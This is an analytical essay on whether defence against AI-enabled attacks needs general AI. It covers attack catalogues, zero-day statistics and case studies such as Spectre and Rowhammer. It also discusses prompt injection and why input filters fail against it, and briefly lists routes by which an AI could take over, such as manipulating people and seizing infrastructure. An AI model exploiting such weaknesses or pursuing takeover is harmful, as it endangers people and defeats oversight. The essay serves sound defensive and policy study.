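# Would general AI invent kinds of attack that defenders have not foreseen?

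## What is the claim that defence needs a general AI?

Defensive AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, block or repair attacks on computers, infrastructure and people. Most of these programs do a single job, such as detecting card fraud, identifying phishing emails or searching code for flaws that an intruder could use. Researchers and policy writers disagree about whether a collection of such programs could protect a society once somebody has built an AI that works across most fields.

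The doubters argue that defenders need a general AI of their own. They reason that builders design specialised tools against attacks they have thought of, while a more general AI could combine knowledge from several fields into attacks that nobody has thought of, which those tools would miss. If this is right, a country that gives up general AI because it is dangerous also gives up its protection against anyone who builds one anyway.

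### Narrow systems, general systems and threat models

A narrow system is an AI that is built for one field or task and cannot plan across others. The usual example is a chess program, whose moves may surprise a grandmaster but which can only play chess. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats this mixture of surprising results and predictable scope as one way to define narrow AI. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025) gives a defensive example, a model that learns what normal behaviour looks like from large records of normal activity and known attacks, then flags departures from it.

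A general system is an AI that can learn, reason and plan across most fields in which people work. Authors differ on how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or above the level of top experts. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples of the general type, since one model can write code, analyse an image and learn a task that its developers never trained it for. Generality is a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement below depends on how much of it each author has in mind.

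A threat model is the defender's list of who might attack, what they can do and which routes they might take. A bank's might include a thief with a stolen card number and a clerk who can alter accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, lists better threat models for AI-assisted attackers as a priority.

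### The proposal to build only tools

The question arises because some authors want nobody to build the most general systems. Aguirre's essay is the main proposal of this sort. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to stop developers from building them, mainly by limiting computation. An initial cap would limit the total computation that goes into any model's output to 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, and a model could run at no more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Governments could check compliance through the few companies that supply the specialised chips. Developers who combined all three properties anyway would face strict liability, which means they would be answerable for harm even if nobody proved fault.

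Aguirre calls the systems he would still permit Tool AI. The term covers narrow AI and general-purpose AI of about average human ability, under guaranteed human control. Several components, none of them close to full AGI, could together form a highly general system that people can still monitor, an idea he traces in part to Eric Drexler's model of AI services. The objection that narrow tools miss unforeseen attacks therefore applies fully only to a stricter policy that would allow only single-purpose systems. It applies to Aguirre's policy to the extent that the tools he permits are less general than the attacker's system.

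Aguirre wants the United States to replace the race to AGI with something like an Apollo programme for secure and controllable technology. The programme would build security mechanisms into chips and use AI to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove mathematically that it has stated properties. He argues that society has an enormous number of points at which an attacker could get in, and that this investment would protect it far better than racing would. He grants that well-behaved general AI might be able to contain a rogue one, but only if people delegated huge authority to it, which would bring about the loss of control he is trying to prevent.

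Aguirre expects any level of AI capability that somebody develops to spread in the long run, and he concedes that robust mechanisms to defend against the resulting risks do not exist yet. His cap on computation would also become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He leaves open whether the most capable systems would follow the same trend, but if they did, a system that needed the full 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need about a hundredth of that after five years.

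Others doubt that a ban would hold even at the start. Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, points to countries with weak rules, companies and armies that skimp on safety when they compete, and criminals who ignore the rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of only months in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could decide a conflict, so each party to a treaty would have a strong reason to break it secretly. If either is right, the tools would have to protect everyone else from whoever broke the ban.

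### The argument in four premises

Bengio makes the case for a stronger defender himself. He imagines a cyberattack by millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way that no human team could devise, and observes that existing defences have human-driven attacks in view. Against an enemy smarter than humans, he concludes, it seems logical to enlist help that is also smarter than humans. He does not want a race to build it. He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories, spread over several democracies, that would develop defensive AI in confidence. Spelled out, the general argument has four premises:

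1. A narrow defensive tool covers only the types of attack that its builders anticipated.
2. A general system can combine fields into attacks of types that nobody anticipated.
3. Some of these attacks would be feasible and severe.
4. Where narrow tools fail, only a comparably general system could find or stop such attacks in time.

The conclusion is that narrow systems cannot replace general AI in defence. It depends on all four premises, and each could be false while the other three are true.

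*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives some indirect support to the claim about what narrow tools cover. It argues that developers' controls on training data, outputs and access all depend on assumptions about the attacker's resources and abilities, which become less trustworthy as AI agents improve. However, these controls are meant to prevent the misuse of AI agents, not to guard a target. The detector in the *Bulletin* article is evidence against the claim. A program that has learned what normal activity looks like can flag an attack that is on nobody's list, provided that the attack looks abnormal in the data the program sees. If narrow tools can do this reliably, or can block whole classes of attack without knowing the individual attacks, the argument fails at its first step, however inventive the attacker is.

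The claim that general systems would invent new types of attack rests mostly on forecasts about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and to produce "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim in a book that Kraus (2025) reviews in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. These forecasts concern systems far more capable than a well-educated adult. An AI only as capable as such an adult would be fast, tireless and easy to copy, but it would have no obvious advantage in originality over the people who already plan attacks. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the forecast more directly. It describes the routes to an AI takeover as "somewhat definable and consistent", and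 argues that they often involve exploiting weak points in systems, manipulating people and seizing resources or infrastructure. These categories are so broad, though, that a method nobody has seen could still fit one of them. If general systems produced only known types of attack, the defender's threat model would already include them, and the remaining task would be to keep up with the attacker's speed and numbers.

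An attack can be new and still fail. Kraus objects to Yudkowsky and Soares that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could strengthen each obstacle in their story of an AI takeover. For example, AI companies could guard their models better against theft, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Aguirre calculates that a task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. He uses this calculation to show how reliable people are in everyday tasks, but it also applies to an attack if the steps succeed or fail independently and the attacker gets one try at each. An attacker who can retry unnoticed is much more likely to succeed. If no new type of attack were both feasible and severe, defenders could learn from the first case and add it to the threat model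 afterwards. They cannot do this if the first case is a catastrophe, so the argument depends on new attacks being severe as well as novel.

Some claim that only a comparably general AI could defend against a general AI. The clearest statement of this claim is an online post, *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, which holds that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. It argues that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI because attacker and defender both need to understand the same systems and search for their weak points. The post describes the thesis as not well argued for and possibly too strong, and also gives the best reason to doubt it, which is that an attacker has to show that one vulnerability exists, while a defender has to show that every part is secure. The defender can do this without searching through all possible attacks, because a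 proof that a piece of software cannot fail in a certain way rules out every attack that depends on that failure. Writing such proofs takes very different skills from hacking.

This last claim could be false in two ways. First, something other than a general AI might fill the gap that narrow tools leave, such as verified software, human investigators, or the measures that Bengio and colleagues group under societal resilience, which means preparing and hardening society for failures and misuse. Second, nothing might fill it. Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful and well-behaved general AIs would fail to stop hostile ones in many scenarios. In that case, the sensible response would be to prevent hostile systems from being created, through something like Aguirre's ban.

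Even if all four premises are true, they do not by themselves justify a general AI that acts on its own, because a defender might need a general system's knowledge without needing its autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms theories and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own, and that can serve as a guardrail by judging whether an action poses an unacceptable risk. Under this proposal, the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, which fits the symmetry thesis on ability but not on agency. Aguirre also sees a use for general systems that are smart but passive.

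The argument depends on all four premises, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as statistically independent would give all four together a chance of about 41%. Given those odds, that figure is probably too low, because a more capable attacker makes novelty, severity and the need for a matching defender all more likely. The premises still need different evidence. For instance, proof that an AI had invented a new type of attack would not show whether the attack works outside a laboratory or whether an existing barrier would stop it. Showing that a premise is false would not prove that narrow tools are enough, since defenders might want general AI for other reasons, such as speed or cost.

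### Cheaper attacks, new instances and new types

Much of the evidence people cite for the argument supports a different claim, such as that AI makes known attacks easier to carry out. Aguirre gives the example of scams and phishing, which become far more effective when machines can impersonate people on a large scale. These attacks may do great damage, but the method is old and defenders know what to look for.

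Another claim is that AI finds new instances of known types. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%, to more than eleven times the earlier number. This is an emergency for the people who maintain that software, because they must repair flaws many times faster than before, and an attacker with the same model can look for the ones they have not reached. But the count does not show that any of those flaws belonged to a type unknown to security engineers. A narrow system that finds and repairs software flaws is a reasonable response to such an increase.

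The four-premise argument depends on a third claim, that AI invents new types of attack. Only this claim gives a reason to think a narrow tool would fail because it is narrow, rather than because it is too slow or too few people have installed it.

In practice the three can be hard to separate, as Bengio's own example shows. Computer viruses are decades old, and millions of them at once might be only a cheaper and larger version of a known attack, but their coordination might be new. Lower costs can also do more than increase the number of old attacks. Aguirre notes that some social systems work only because certain activities remain expensive or take a lot of human effort, and he asks what happens when tricking people into letting an intruder past security becomes cheap and free of risk. If all of a target's defences relied on a familiar trick being expensive, the same trick at a thousandth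 of the price could get past them all.

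## When is an attack outside the known categories?

Whether an AI has invented a new type of attack depends on the list of known types used for comparison. No attack would be new if the list had a single entry such as "obtaining something by breaking a rule", and every attack would be new if each incident had its own entry. Security engineers use lists between these extremes, so the editors' decisions about how finely to divide attacks largely determine what later counts as new.

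### How ATT&CK and CWE are built

ATT&CK, the best-known list, catalogues what intruders do in computer networks. The American non-profit MITRE began it in 2013 so its researchers could test how well they detected documented intruder behaviour, and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as an intruder's immediate goal, such as obtaining passwords, a technique as a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique as a more specific way. Below these are procedures, the exact steps that particular intruders took. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Some of the growth since 2015 comes from wider coverage, because the original version covered only Windows.

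According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), analysts base ATT&CK entries mainly on public reports of real intrusions, and add published research when they think intruders are likely to adopt it. When they find behaviour that no entry covers, they can create a technique or sub-technique, or widen an existing entry to include it. Strom and colleagues call this process "as much of an art as it is a science". One question analysts ask is whether defenders would need a different way to detect or block the behaviour.

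In SQL injection, text that a visitor enters on a website reaches the database and runs as a command. It is one of the most familiar flaws on the web, yet ATT&CK has no separate technique for it. ATT&CK's analysts treat it as a detail of a broader technique, exploiting public-facing software, because defenders detect and fix the many forms of that technique in much the same way. By this reasoning, ATT&CK would not have gained a technique if someone had invented SQL injection in 2020.

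MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists the types of mistake in software and hardware that attackers can exploit. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* describes four levels, from pillar (the most abstract) through class and base to variant (the most specific). (A CWE "variant" is a level in the catalogue, whereas a variant of an attack is a known method with a detail changed.) Anyone can propose an entry, but MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires the proposer to name related weaknesses, so each new entry is linked to existing ones. The editors have doubts about the divisions, and MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content* includes the question of whether to split some entries or merge others.

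The number of entries can therefore change a lot without anyone inventing a new attack. In 2020, MITRE reorganised ATT&CK's 266 techniques into 156 techniques and 260 sub-techniques, as Reiber, Kennedy and Peris report. In April 2026 it split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes this as one of the biggest changes in that release. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that MITRE also added a technique called Social Engineering, with impersonation and email spoofing beneath it. Anyone who measured novelty by counting new entries would have recorded social engineering as new that month, although confidence tricks are older than computers.

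### Why the catalogues lag

An entry appears only after someone has seen or demonstrated the attack, and sometimes long after. ATT&CK had no tactic for disrupting or destroying systems until 2019, when ransomware and disk-wiping programs were already a growing problem. Other attacks are missing because the editors never hear of them. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and MITRE accepts no leaked or classified material as evidence. An intelligence agency could therefore use a method for years without it appearing in ATT&CK.

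Sometimes an attack is missing from a public database only because people have stopped adding entries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public sources on attacks against AI and reports 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The lack of later entries does not mean that researchers found no more vulnerabilities after 2023.

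ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a lower threshold than ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now carries a maturity label, and the label "feasible" marks a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting. Even so, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, found gaps. They sorted known attacks on AI systems into eleven types, some with subtypes, and five of these types and subtypes were missing from ATLAS:

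- attribute inference, which uses a model to work out a private fact about a person in its training data
- property inference, which does the same for a fact about the training data as a whole
- prompt stealing, which recovers the prompt behind a model's output
- adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further to make it harmful
- Rowhammer, which breaks the assumption that a program can change only the memory it has permission to write to.

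All five were missing from ATLAS but already in the research literature. Rowhammer is especially hard to place. Kiribuchi and colleagues give it its own heading, but they match it to "model extraction" (copying a model), a category it shares with other attacks in the taxonomy of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's taxonomy also has three separate identifiers for model poisoning (tampering with the model itself). NIST sorts attacks by the type of system and the attacker's purpose, whereas the Japanese guide sorts them by method.

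ATLAS has grown since that comparison. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly releases. Faster releases shorten the delay before a new attack is listed, but they cannot remove it. Anyone who claims that an attack is outside the known categories should therefore name the catalogue, its version and the level at which the attack has no entry, and give some evidence that the attack was unknown elsewhere.

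### A scale of novelty

ATT&CK's analysts ask whether defenders would have to detect or block a behaviour differently. A five-level scale based on that question would depend less on how anyone has divided a catalogue.

| Level | What is new | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, new target | The victim | The existing defence, installed in one more place |
| Variant | A detail of a known method | A defence against the method as a whole, since one that recognises only the old detail will miss it |
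| Recombination | The mixture or order of known methods | A working defence against any step the attack cannot do without |
| New technique | A method that no entry covers | A new way to detect or block it, while older defences still limit the damage |
| New kind | The failure of an assumption that all existing defences of the target share | A defence that does not rely on that assumption |

The levels up to "new technique" describe how an attack differs from earlier attacks, while "new kind" describes its effect on a target's defences, so an attack can be both. For example, a recombination is also a new kind if every one of the target's defences relies on two of the attack's steps never occurring together. The same attack may be a new kind for one bank but not for another, because an assumption that all of the first bank's defences rely on may play no part in the second's.

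An attack's name is a poor guide to how new it is. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024*, James Kettle invites nominations for an annual prize. He distinguishes individual flaws, which he thinks age poorly, from techniques that researchers can apply to other systems, and he also accepts refinements of known attacks. One nomination, DoubleClickjacking, has the phrase "a new era" in its title. Its method is a variant of an older trick in which a web page gets users to click on something they cannot see. But it bypasses the protections that websites use against that trick, so it is a new kind of attack for a site with no other safeguard.

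The philosopher Margaret Boden draws similar distinctions among three forms of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules. Transformational creativity changes a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Her example of transformation is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which required him to give up the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms.

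In these terms, exploration produces variants and combination produces recombinations. A new kind of attack resembles transformation because it succeeds where the defenders' rules about what can happen are wrong. The resemblance is imperfect because Kekulé had to rethink a rule, whereas an attacker may find a false assumption through ordinary exploration, without knowing that anyone relied on it. A narrow program that searches for software flaws could in principle do the same, so a new kind of attack does not by itself prove that a general system produced it.

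Boden accepts that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation. Even a trivial change to a rule makes something possible that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Deciding whether an attack is a new technique or a new kind takes a similar judgement, but defenders can at least check theirs by testing which of their defences fail.

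She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If an AI worked out for itself an attack that an obscure paper described in 1995, that would be evidence that it can invent attacks, but defenders could have learned of the attack from the paper. Defenders often have not read such papers, so an attack can also be new to a particular target. A hospital with no security staff may not foresee a method that specialists have discussed for decades. The hospital lacks knowledge that other people have, and a general AI is only one way it could get that knowledge.

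### Where new attacks come from

New attacks have at least four sources, and they bear differently on the argument for general AI.

New technology gives attackers new things to attack. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that AI systems create openings for techniques that fit no existing category of threat intelligence. An attacker of ordinary ability may be the first to notice such an opening, because the target itself is new. Defenders get some warning, since they know when they install something new.

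Attackers can also create new kinds of attack by combining existing techniques. The argument that general AI would invent unforeseen attacks relies mainly on this possibility, because a system that knows several fields has more techniques to combine.

Many defences work only if the attacker lacks time, money or skill, and sometimes that assumption proves false. One nomination on Kettle's list concerns facial recognition that cannot tell a live face from a synthetic one. Such a system is safe only while impostors cannot produce a convincing image of someone else's face. An AI could cause this sort of novelty without having an original idea, as with the cheap deception that worries Aguirre.

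Finally, research can show that existing technology behaves in ways its designers did not expect. Rowhammer exploits a physical effect in memory chips, and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits a side effect of how processors save time. The vulnerable machines were already in use, so their owners had not installed anything new that would have shown them where to look. An AI capable of original research could make more such discoveries, and its depth in one field might matter more than its breadth.

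### Is prompt injection old or new?

Applications built on large language models often put the developer's instructions and outside text, such as a job applicant's CV, into a single prompt. If the outside text contains an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022.

There is a good case that prompt injection is an old flaw. Like SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, it works because a system treats data as instructions. MITRE accordingly lists prompt injection, as *CWE-1427*, under the broader class of command injection. A contributor submitted the entry in June 2024 and MITRE published it that November, about two years after the attack got its name.

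In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by enforcing the database's separation between commands and data. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. He thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase adapted from another old flaw, the confused deputy, in which an attacker gets a program to use privileges that the attacker does not have. His alternative therefore also starts from an existing category, although he stresses that engineers can fix the original confused deputy flaw.

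The choice of category affects what developers do. If an attack is filed under command injection, the natural remedy is to clean user input by removing misleading or dangerous characters. The CWE entry lists this remedy, and MITRE rates it as highly effective. It can work when the input has a strict format, such as an identification number, but David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

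On the scale above, prompt injection is at least a new technique, since the standard fix for SQL injection does not work against it. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* lists it as a separate technique in ATLAS. Whether it is also a new kind of attack depends on the application. It was a new kind for any application whose defences all assumed that instructions can be separated from data, because that assumption is false of language models. But if the developer had limited what the model could do, for example by giving it no more privileges than the author of the text it was processing, that limit would hold whatever the text said. David C recommends such limits, which do not require a list of possible injections.

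The example also reveals an ambiguity in the claim that narrow tools cover only the attacks their builders anticipated. A defender in 2021 could have included "injection" in the threat model and still had no tool that would stop prompt injection. Another defender might never have thought of injection but restricted the program so tightly that the attack achieved nothing.

### How many attacks can known parts make?

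A catalogue could contain every technique in existence and still include almost none of the attacks that people could assemble from them. Take 200 techniques, slightly fewer than ATT&CK has for business networks, and suppose that an attack is an ordered chain of five different ones. There are 200 choices for the opening step, 199 for the next, and so on:

200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 = 304,278,004,800 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>11</sup>

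A record of a million different chains would cover about three in every million of these, so a comparison that looks at one technique at a time cannot detect a recombination. For instance, when the AI company Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, the result showed which techniques people had used but not how they fit together. *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describes a tool for recording this, Attack Flow, which turns the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence.

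The number of possible chains depends on how finely techniques are divided, just as much as the number of techniques does. When MITRE consolidated 266 techniques into 156 in 2020, the number of possible five-step chains fell from about 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 8.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>, although what intruders could do had not changed.

Most of these chains also make no sense. For example, an intruder cannot copy files out of a network before getting into it. If an attack has to use five particular tactics in a fixed order, with one technique for each, and the 200 techniques divide evenly among 15 tactics, each step has about 13.3 options. That leaves 13.3<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 420,000 chains, which is about one in 700,000 of the original number. In real intrusions, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and intruders change their goals as they go, so the true number of workable chains is uncertain.

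Boden makes a similar point about creativity. A computer can produce new combinations indefinitely, but picking out the valuable ones is hard because it takes rich knowledge of the world. In 2009 she judged that no AI system had such knowledge. Large language models have since supplied much of it, which makes it more plausible that a general system could find workable combinations across fields.

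A chain fails if any of its steps fails, which helps the defender somewhat. A defender who could completely block 100 of the 200 techniques would break about 97% of the five-step chains, including those nobody had thought of. But an attacker needs only one chain that works, and the remaining 3% is about nine billion chains, counting those that make no sense.

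## How often do new kinds of attack appear in computer security?

Attackers could assemble far more attacks than any catalogue lists, but they may rarely try. The best evidence comes from zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. Finding one takes skill or money, so zero-days should include some of attackers' most inventive work. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, has kept a list of publicly known cases since mid-2014.

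### Google's counts of zero-days

Defenders detected and disclosed 58 zero-days in 2021. Stone reports in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* that only two of them stood out to Project Zero as novel. Both belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones by the spyware company NSO Group. The other 56 resembled flaws that were already public. Thirty-nine of the 58 (67%) were memory-corruption flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. Attackers have relied on such flaws for decades.

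Two novel zero-days out of 58 is 3.4%. If the zero-days were independent draws from a large population, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share would be about 1% to 12%. The real uncertainty is greater because the two novel cases were parts of one attack. Project Zero also had no formal test of novelty. One of the two counted as novel because it broke out of the phone's sandbox (a walled-off area for risky files) using only logic errors. Stone calls this one of the few such cases the team had seen, so it had happened before.

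Google's reviews of other years measure different things:

| Year | Zero-days | What Google counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | Closely related to a publicly disclosed flaw | 6 (25%) |
| 2021 | 58, later revised to 69 | Novel | 2 (3%) |
| 2022 | 41 | Variant of a previously reported flaw | 17 (41%) |
| 2025 | 90 | Neither | No figure |

The 24 zero-days of 2022 that were not variants (41 minus 17) did not necessarily use new methods. Google calls a flaw a variant when it closely resembles a particular flaw that somebody has already reported. Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, gives the example of a group that exploited four near-identical flaws in Internet Explorer within about two years, using the same method each time. Some of the related zero-days of 2020 differed from their predecessors by only a line or two of code. Flaws that are not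 variants range from ordinary mistakes in a different program, such as another memory error, to true inventions, and most are routine.

The two measures can also conflict, because a zero-day attack combines a flaw with a method of exploiting it. The main flaw in FORCEDENTRY was of a classic type, but the method was new. This distinction seriously limits the 2021 figure, because a sample of the attack code was public for only five of the 58 zero-days. For most of the others, Project Zero could compare the flaws with earlier ones but could not study the methods, so some of the 56 may have been more original than they looked.

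The variant counts are still useful because they measure how much of the danger defenders could have prevented with what they already knew. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports that more than 20% of the zero-days of 2022 were variants of ones that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. Software makers had often fixed only the specific flaw they had seen and left similar flaws in place.

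*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the review for 2025, counts 90 zero-days, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Memory-safety errors made up roughly 35% of the 2025 total. Other recurring types included command injection, missing permission checks, and faults in a product's basic design. Charrier and colleagues call the year's flaws "known, yet prolific" problems. They do not estimate how many were novel, although they mention that spyware vendors found new techniques for getting past recently added protections. One route into Android may also have been new to the public, but they had previously seen attackers take it using flaws that already had fixes. The 2021 review is still the only one of these that counts novel flaws, and it is five years old.

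### What researchers produce when novelty pays

Security researchers get no credit for publishing an old method, whereas attackers gain nothing from originality if an old method works. PortSwigger, a company that makes tools for testing websites, runs an annual prize for new web attacks, which James Kettle organises. The community made 121 nominations for 2024, and 103 remained after Kettle removed those that were outdated, off topic or not innovative. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, Kettle reports 63 nominations for the following year and guesses that there were fewer because AI had distracted people.

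His short descriptions of the ten winners for 2025 are enough to place them roughly on the five-level scale of novelty:

| Level | Place in the top ten, and the idea |
|---|---|
| Same method, new target | 10th: programs that interpret the same input differently, with examples from many languages<br>9th: old flaws that reappear in a newer web protocol |
| Variant | 7th: a known way of corrupting stored web pages, moved to an internal store<br>4th: a long-known weakness in how software converts unusual characters<br>2nd: a data leak specific to one framework, extended to others |
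| Recombination | 6th: several minor browser quirks that together reveal the size of a private response<br>1st: tricks from SQL injection, carried over to web-page templates |
| New technique | 8th: a leak through the order in which a browser opens its connections<br>5th: a flaw in a Microsoft component, developed into a way to take over several products<br>3rd: a way to make the result of a hidden request visible |
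| New kind | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. A stricter judge would call the eighth entry a variant because it belongs to a known family of browser leaks, and the fifth could drop a level for similar reasons. "None" in the last row means only that Kettle's descriptions don't identify an assumption that all of a typical website's defences relied on.

Even the entries that experts chose for their innovation are mostly adaptations, and the winner applied old ideas in a new place. The second-place entry for 2024 similarly applied ideas from memory corruption to attacks on databases. LiveOverflow, a member of the judging panel, remarked that great progress in research often happens where fields meet. This entry supports the claim that combining fields produces new attacks, but both fields were specialities within computer security, so a system that knew only computer security could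 have combined them.

Another entry for 2024 shows that experts can wrongly dismiss an attack they have foreseen. Kettle had thought of this one some time earlier, but he was sure that servers would reject the input it required. Other researchers tried it, and it worked on thousands of websites hosted by Google.

We cannot calculate a rate of innovation from the prize, because nobody knows how many ideas researchers tried without success, and people nominate only the interesting results. But it shows that people can find dozens of somewhat new web attacks each year when they have a reason to look. So the small number of novel zero-days probably does not mean that there was nothing left to discover.

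### Four methods that broke an assumption

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. Cipher designers had assumed that an attacker sees only the messages that go in and come out. The attack needed only a clock and ciphers from the 1970s, so everything it required had been public for about 20 years. Kocher's new step was to study an unintended effect of existing technology. Attacks of this kind are called side-channel attacks, and *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) lists power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound among the other effects that researchers have since used to extract secrets.

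Rowhammer broke the assumption that using one part of a computer's memory leaves the rest unchanged. Memory chips store data as tiny electrical charges arranged in rows. A program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to write to them. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the original 2014 paper, reports the effect in 110 of 129 memory modules. The earliest affected module dates from 2010.

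The effect had not been exploitable for long, because it appeared only as manufacturers packed memory more tightly. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that people in the industry knew of it by 2012. His group looked for it because they knew of a similar disturbance in flash memory, a different type of chip. A conference rejected their paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next one also voted against it. The first affected modules preceded the paper by about four years. Project Zero built the first working attack in 2015. The attack was new because the technology had changed and because researchers had applied an idea from a neighbouring field.

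Spectre exploits a shortcut that makes processors faster. The processor guesses what a program will do next and works ahead, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves, in the processor's short-term memory, traces that another program can detect by timing. Engineers had assumed that discarded work has no effect on security. Kocher and colleagues explain that many separate protections depended on this false assumption, including the barriers that keep one program from reading another's data.

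According to Hackaday (2018), Intel's main line of processors had executed instructions speculatively in this way since 1995. Kocher and colleagues describe Spectre as combining three known methods: side channels, deliberately induced faults, and the reuse of fragments of a program's own code. The last of the three dates from 2007, so all of them had been public for about a decade. Spectre therefore recombines known methods, but it is also a new kind of attack for any machine that relied on those barriers alone.

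FORCEDENTRY broke the assumption that a picture cannot run an attacker's program if its format has no programming language. Beer and Groß (2021), also of Project Zero, found that the attackers had used the format's drawing operations to build a small computer inside the software that opens images. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attackers found a new use for parts that had been public for some 20 years, since the format dates from the late 1990s and the code that reads it was freely available. The technique was new, but it was not a new kind of attack for the phone as a whole, because the sandbox still held and the attackers needed a second exploit to get out of it.

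Spectre is evidence that long delays between ingredients and discovery don't always mean an idea was hard to have. Several people found it, or its close relative Meltdown, independently and at almost the same time. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Anders Fogh, who came close to finding it, argues that the flaw was "ripe" after years of published work by many groups. On this view, the last step took persistence and knowledge of the literature more than rare genius. Jann Horn of Project Zero made the discovery first, working alone and starting with Intel's manuals. This amazed a member of a rival team, which had several groups and clues about where to start (Fortune, 2018).

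If discoveries develop in this way, an AI that has read everything could shorten the delay for whichever side runs it. Researchers published three of these four methods before anyone is known to have used them in an attack. But publication did not end the danger, because people can keep finding variants of a single new kind of attack for years. Memory makers advertised a later generation of chips as free of Rowhammer, but in 2020 Mutlu and his colleagues got around the protection. A post on Bruce Schneier's blog, *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, reports that researchers found seven more Spectre-type attacks by working through the possibilities systematically.

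### Why attackers rarely innovate

The rate may be low because attackers lack the ability to innovate. The FORCEDENTRY exploit took more than 70,000 drawing commands, and Beer and Groß rank it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen. Few groups could have built it, but a group that cannot invent an attack may be able to buy one. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues linked more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since they began tracking.

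The other explanation, which Stone favours, is that attackers do not need to innovate because public methods work. One Android zero-day of 2021 exploited a flaw that developers had discussed on a public mailing list in 2016. Somebody had written a fix, but nobody merged it until July 2021, after defenders had caught attackers using the flaw. The spyware makers who targeted Samsung phones through images also had an easy task. Charrier and colleagues found that the vulnerable software lacked several standard protections, so a single flaw gave the attackers access to all of a victim's photos and videos.

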